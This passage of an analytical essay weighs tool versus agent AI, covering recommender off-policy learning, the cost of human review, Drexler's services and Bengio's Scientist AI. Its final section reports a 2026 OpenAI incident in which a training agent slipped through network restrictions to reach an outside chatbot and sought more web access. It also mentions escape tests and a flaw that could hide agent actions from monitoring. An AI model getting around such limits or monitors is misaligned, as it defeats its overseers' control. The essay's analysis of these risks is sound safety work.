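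*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), a later paper that builds on their method, defines the goal of such a system as maximising the expected total reward over a sequence of recommendations, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a viewer would watch a familiar video for ten minutes and then leave, but would watch an unfamiliar one for six minutes and then another video for eight. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the unfamiliar video is worth 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 13.2 minutes, more than the familiar one's 10. A system that scores only the next video would still recommend the familiar one.

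"Off-policy" in both titles means the system learns from records of what a different policy showed people. The recommender in the 2026 paper cannot try anything out during training and has only records collected beforehand. These records are skewed toward whatever the old policy showed most often. The correction weights each record by the probability that the new policy would make that recommendation, divided by the probability that the old policy would.

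*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of this correction. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best, for an average reward of 4. A learner that ignores the imbalance mostly recommends items from the middle of the range and averages 5.5. With the correction, the learner finds the best item and gets 10. All of this improvement comes from using the old records better.

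YouTube's gain is therefore weak evidence that choosing data makes a system more intelligent, because YouTube used a method designed for learning from data that another policy had chosen. Once the new recommender is running, its choices shape the next records, but a reward for watching does not necessarily make those records informative. In another simulation in the survey, one item has a reward of 10, the next has 9, and the rest have 1. The standard correction recommends the best item almost every time, and a system that kept doing this would learn almost nothing more about the others.

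People can still approve such a system by testing each new version before its release. One review then covers an enormous number of recommendations. But the reviewers see only how the policy behaves in tests and on average, so they may miss what it does to an unusual viewer.

### When reviewers stop helping

Branwen argues that human approval slows a system down, and also that people lose the ability to check a system that is better than they are. His clearest example in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves their programs suggested. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move.

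Human review can become harder to justify as a system improves. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are bad. A reviewer catches half of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. The review prevents 50 bad actions and blocks 99 good ones, so it is worthwhile if a bad action does at least twice as much harm as a good one does good. Now suppose the system improves until only 0.1% of its proposals are bad. With the same accuracy, the reviewer prevents 5 bad actions and blocks about 100 good ones, so a bad action has to do 20 times as much harm as a good one does good. If long runs of good proposals also make reviewers less attentive, the ratio rises further.

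In chess, a blunder loses one game, so a ratio of 20 is enough to make the human a liability. In a chemical plant or a power grid, one bad action may outweigh thousands of good ones, so a reviewer who catches half of the bad ones is still worth having. A company under competitive pressure may still remove the reviewer to save time if it would not pay for most of the damage.

Branwen also notes that people who rate language models' answers easily accept text that is fluent but wrong, or that they would need extensive research to check. People could approve a ranked list of experiments just as uncritically. A chemist can see that a proposed temperature would melt the equipment, but may be unable to tell whether the first experiment on the list is more informative than the fifth. Spotting hazards matters more for safety than checking the ranking, and people can keep doing it for longer as the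 system improves.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, offered a different reason to think tools could compete. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of separate AI services, each with a bounded task. According to Scott Alexander's review on *Slate Star Codex*, a superhuman translation service would translate extremely well and not want to do anything else, including get better at translating.

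Drexler applies this to AI research too. Developers could build several services that each solve one kind of research problem, and human researchers would combine the results. He accepts that somebody could automate every part, but thinks it would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. He also expects someone to eventually build a dangerous general agent, and hopes that by then people will have powerful services to detect and contain it.

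Data selection fits this picture well, since DAiSy, the program that ranked pretraining text for another model, is close to a bounded service. Alexander nevertheless doubted that developers could always separate thinking from agency. People and animals direct their attention, and people choose which books to read and whose advice to seek. AI had so far solved hard problems without doing this in an agent-like way, he wrote, but systems able to do so might eventually outperform the rest.

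In 2019, separate programs translated text and played Go, and Alexander, in his summary, saw no reason for anyone to write a single program that did both. Language models have since become much more general, so that part of the picture is outdated. This doesn't refute Drexler's central claim. A general model that answers one bounded request at a time is still a service, and Drexler allowed for services with broad knowledge of the world.

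The greater difficulty is connecting the services. Suppose a research project passes through 20 services, and a person takes ten minutes to read each result and hand it to the next. That adds more than three hours, while a short program could pass on all 20 results in seconds. Once someone writes that program and lets it choose which service to call next, the collection can act as an agent even if each part remains a tool. Alexander thought that services would be less effective than agents and that this would create pressure to build agents eventually. He wrote that he did not understand why Drexler disagreed.

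### Experiments designed by a predictor

Bengio and colleagues propose a more detailed design called Scientist AI. It would have intelligence but lack the other two pillars of agency, affordances and goal-directedness. Its world model generates theories that might explain the data, favouring short ones that fit well. Its inference machine then answers questions with probabilities that take all the plausible theories into account.

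To design experiments, the system first learns to estimate how informative they would be. It does this entirely in simulation, in three steps. It picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory from the world model, and then draws a result that would be likely if that theory were true. The score for that result is

log₂ [ *p*(result | theory, experiment) / *p*(result | experiment) ],

where the probability on the bottom is an average over all the theories.

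Suppose two theories are equally likely. Under the first, a solution has a 90% chance of turning blue, and under the second, a 10% chance. The average probability of blue is 50%. If the system draws the first theory and the solution turns blue, the score is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. If it doesn't turn blue, the score is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits, because that result would be evidence for the wrong theory. The average over many draws is 0.53 bits, which is the experiment's expected information gain. A neural network trained on such scores learns to estimate the average for experiments it has not seen.

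Another network then learns to propose experiments. It is more likely to propose those with a higher estimated gain, but it doesn't always propose the best one. If the probability were proportional to the gain, the network would propose an experiment worth 0.6 bits three times as often as one worth 0.2. The system also checks proposals for danger. People then run or simulate the experiment, add the result to the data, and start the next round.

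This design separates Branwen's second step from his third. It uses a trained policy to choose data, and the training resembles reinforcement learning because the network gets credit for proposing good experiments. But that credit is calculated from the system's own probabilities, so the network is not rewarded for anything that happens in the laboratory. Because the score counts information about all the theories, people would still have to choose the subject, as the yeast robot's designers did.

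Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to need much less real data than a language model, because a description of how the world works can be far shorter than the answers to all the questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, while playing well takes a large network. They attribute AlphaGo's superhuman play to the simulated games that the rules made possible, whereas Branwen emphasises the program's ability to act. Both explanations fit what happened, but neither carries over easily to biology, where nobody knows all the rules. Bengio and colleagues concede that systems with an explicit world model have generally been less successful when they had to learn the model. Small errors in a learned model can lead a planner to "false treasures" that exist only in the simulation.

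### Routes back to agency

A predictor can influence the world even if it never runs an experiment, because people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues discuss several ways this could turn a Scientist AI into something like an agent.

If a predictor's training rewarded accuracy over the long run, it might learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict. To prevent this, the proposal is to train it on a fixed set of data, with an objective that nothing in the outside world can affect. Even an honest predictor may face a choice between forecasts that would each come true. A forecast that a bank will fail could make depositors withdraw their money, while a forecast that it will survive could keep them calm. The proposed remedy is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. This removes the forecast's influence, but the predictor then answers a slightly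 different question from the one the user asked.

Questions that assume an impossible event create a similar freedom. The probability of anything given such an event is undefined, so the training objective permits any answer, and a hidden goal could determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues would reject these questions, and also those whose premises are extremely unlikely.

Requests for plans are more dangerous because the search for a plan that is likely to reach some goal can resemble reward maximisation and find the same loopholes. Experiments are also risky because a system could get information by tampering with its source. The designers would exclude such tampering from the experiments the system may propose and have it treat its own computer as outside the world it describes.

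A theory could also contain hidden instructions along with its explanation of the data. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because each extra bit in a theory halves its prior probability, so ten bits of instructions would make it 1,024 times less probable. They say this threat needs more research.

Memory is the route to agency that matters most for competition. A Scientist AI would start afresh with each question, but Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could turn it into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations into the next question. The research cycle they propose comes close to this, because the system uses the results of each experiment to design the next. The main differences are that the system carries no memory between questions and that people decide whether to run the experiments. If a company replaced those people with a robot to save time, it would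 have built most of the loop that Tallinn described in 2011. The arrangement's safety therefore depends partly on the reviewers whose cost the earlier calculation measured.

### Does the predictor have to act to understand causes?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post by a critic of the plan, argues that Bengio's team will always be behind laboratories that let their AI explore. The critic's theoretical reason, which is close to Duraisamy's, is that a learner cannot tell causes from correlations unless it makes assumptions about causes or takes actions. Reinforcement learning lets a system take actions, but that ability is also what makes the system dangerous.

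One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say in ordinary language that one thing causes another. The critic answered that a system relying on what people say would only index what they already know, and that knowing the order of events is of little help.

The critic is right that somebody has to act, but a system can also learn about causes from experiments that people run. The plan includes such experiments, which answers the objection about causes. The objection about speed still holds, because a laboratory whose AI runs its own experiments would get through more rounds in a year. Its advantage would be largest where each round is short.

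The critic also points out that a user might ask how to cure cancer and receive a plan that begins with building an agent. Armstrong made the same argument about tools in 2014. Bengio and colleagues would have the system's own guardrail assess such a plan, so safety would depend on whether the guardrail recognises the danger.

By 2026, the plan, which Bengio is pursuing through the organisation LawZero, was still mostly a design. In the abstract of *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, he promises a set of requirements sufficient to make the predictions non-agentic and honest, but he does not report tests of a finished system. He attributes the rapid rise of agents partly to the commercial value of automating human tasks, which agrees with Branwen's economic argument.

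He also suggests using a Scientist AI to monitor agents and reject dangerous actions. In this role, a tool wouldn't need to compete with agents, because companies could buy both. The tool would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, under each plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and block the action if the risk was too high. A check that took one second would add only 10% to the time taken by a ten-second step. An agent that acts often would need a very low limit on risk. If each of 1,000 independent actions had a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one caused harm would be 63%.

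### Can developers hold back?

Step 4 assumes that companies cannot resist the pressure for long. OpenAI interrupted work on its agents several times in 2026. The September pause is a useful case because it directly covered tool use.

Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of an incident that began with an agent looking for information. On 20 September, a model in training had to answer a question about the author of a blog post, using a stored copy of the web and no live internet. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the model guessed that the question came from a known benchmark and searched for the answer there, again without success. It then found a gap in the network restrictions that let it reach an outside chatbot. After a successful test, it sent the chatbot 18 questions, four of which asked for further ways to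 reach the web.

The agent had extended its own list of actions to learn something, which is the step from tool to agent that worried Karnofsky's critics. OpenAI had not given it that power as a way to get better data. The company says its reward signal already penalised the behaviour correctly, but the agent did it anyway.

OpenAI stopped the training run and said it would not resume training that model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its systems further. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, links the pause to different incidents, but OpenAI attributed it to the network breach in its statement.

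OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days appear to run from the day of the breach, so the wider pause may have been shorter. During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found ways to escape and reach the live internet, and the company repaired the flaws they had used. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company also barred internet access. This shows that developers can take powers away from a system as well as add them.

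The Straits Times adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this.

There were earlier interruptions. In August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company said it had restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how staff lost access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. They regained limited access after the company added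 monitoring and gave users more control.

OpenAI says that its stricter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company under competitive pressure can evidently accept some delay, but these delays were short. METR's time horizons have doubled roughly every four and a half months since GPT-4. If an 11-day pause simply set a developer back 11 days on that trend, its models' horizon would be about 5% shorter than otherwise. By contrast, requiring a person to approve every ten-second step would make each task take four times as long for as long as the policy lasted. OpenAI ended its pauses by tightening security and monitoring around its agents, without requiring a person to approve each action.
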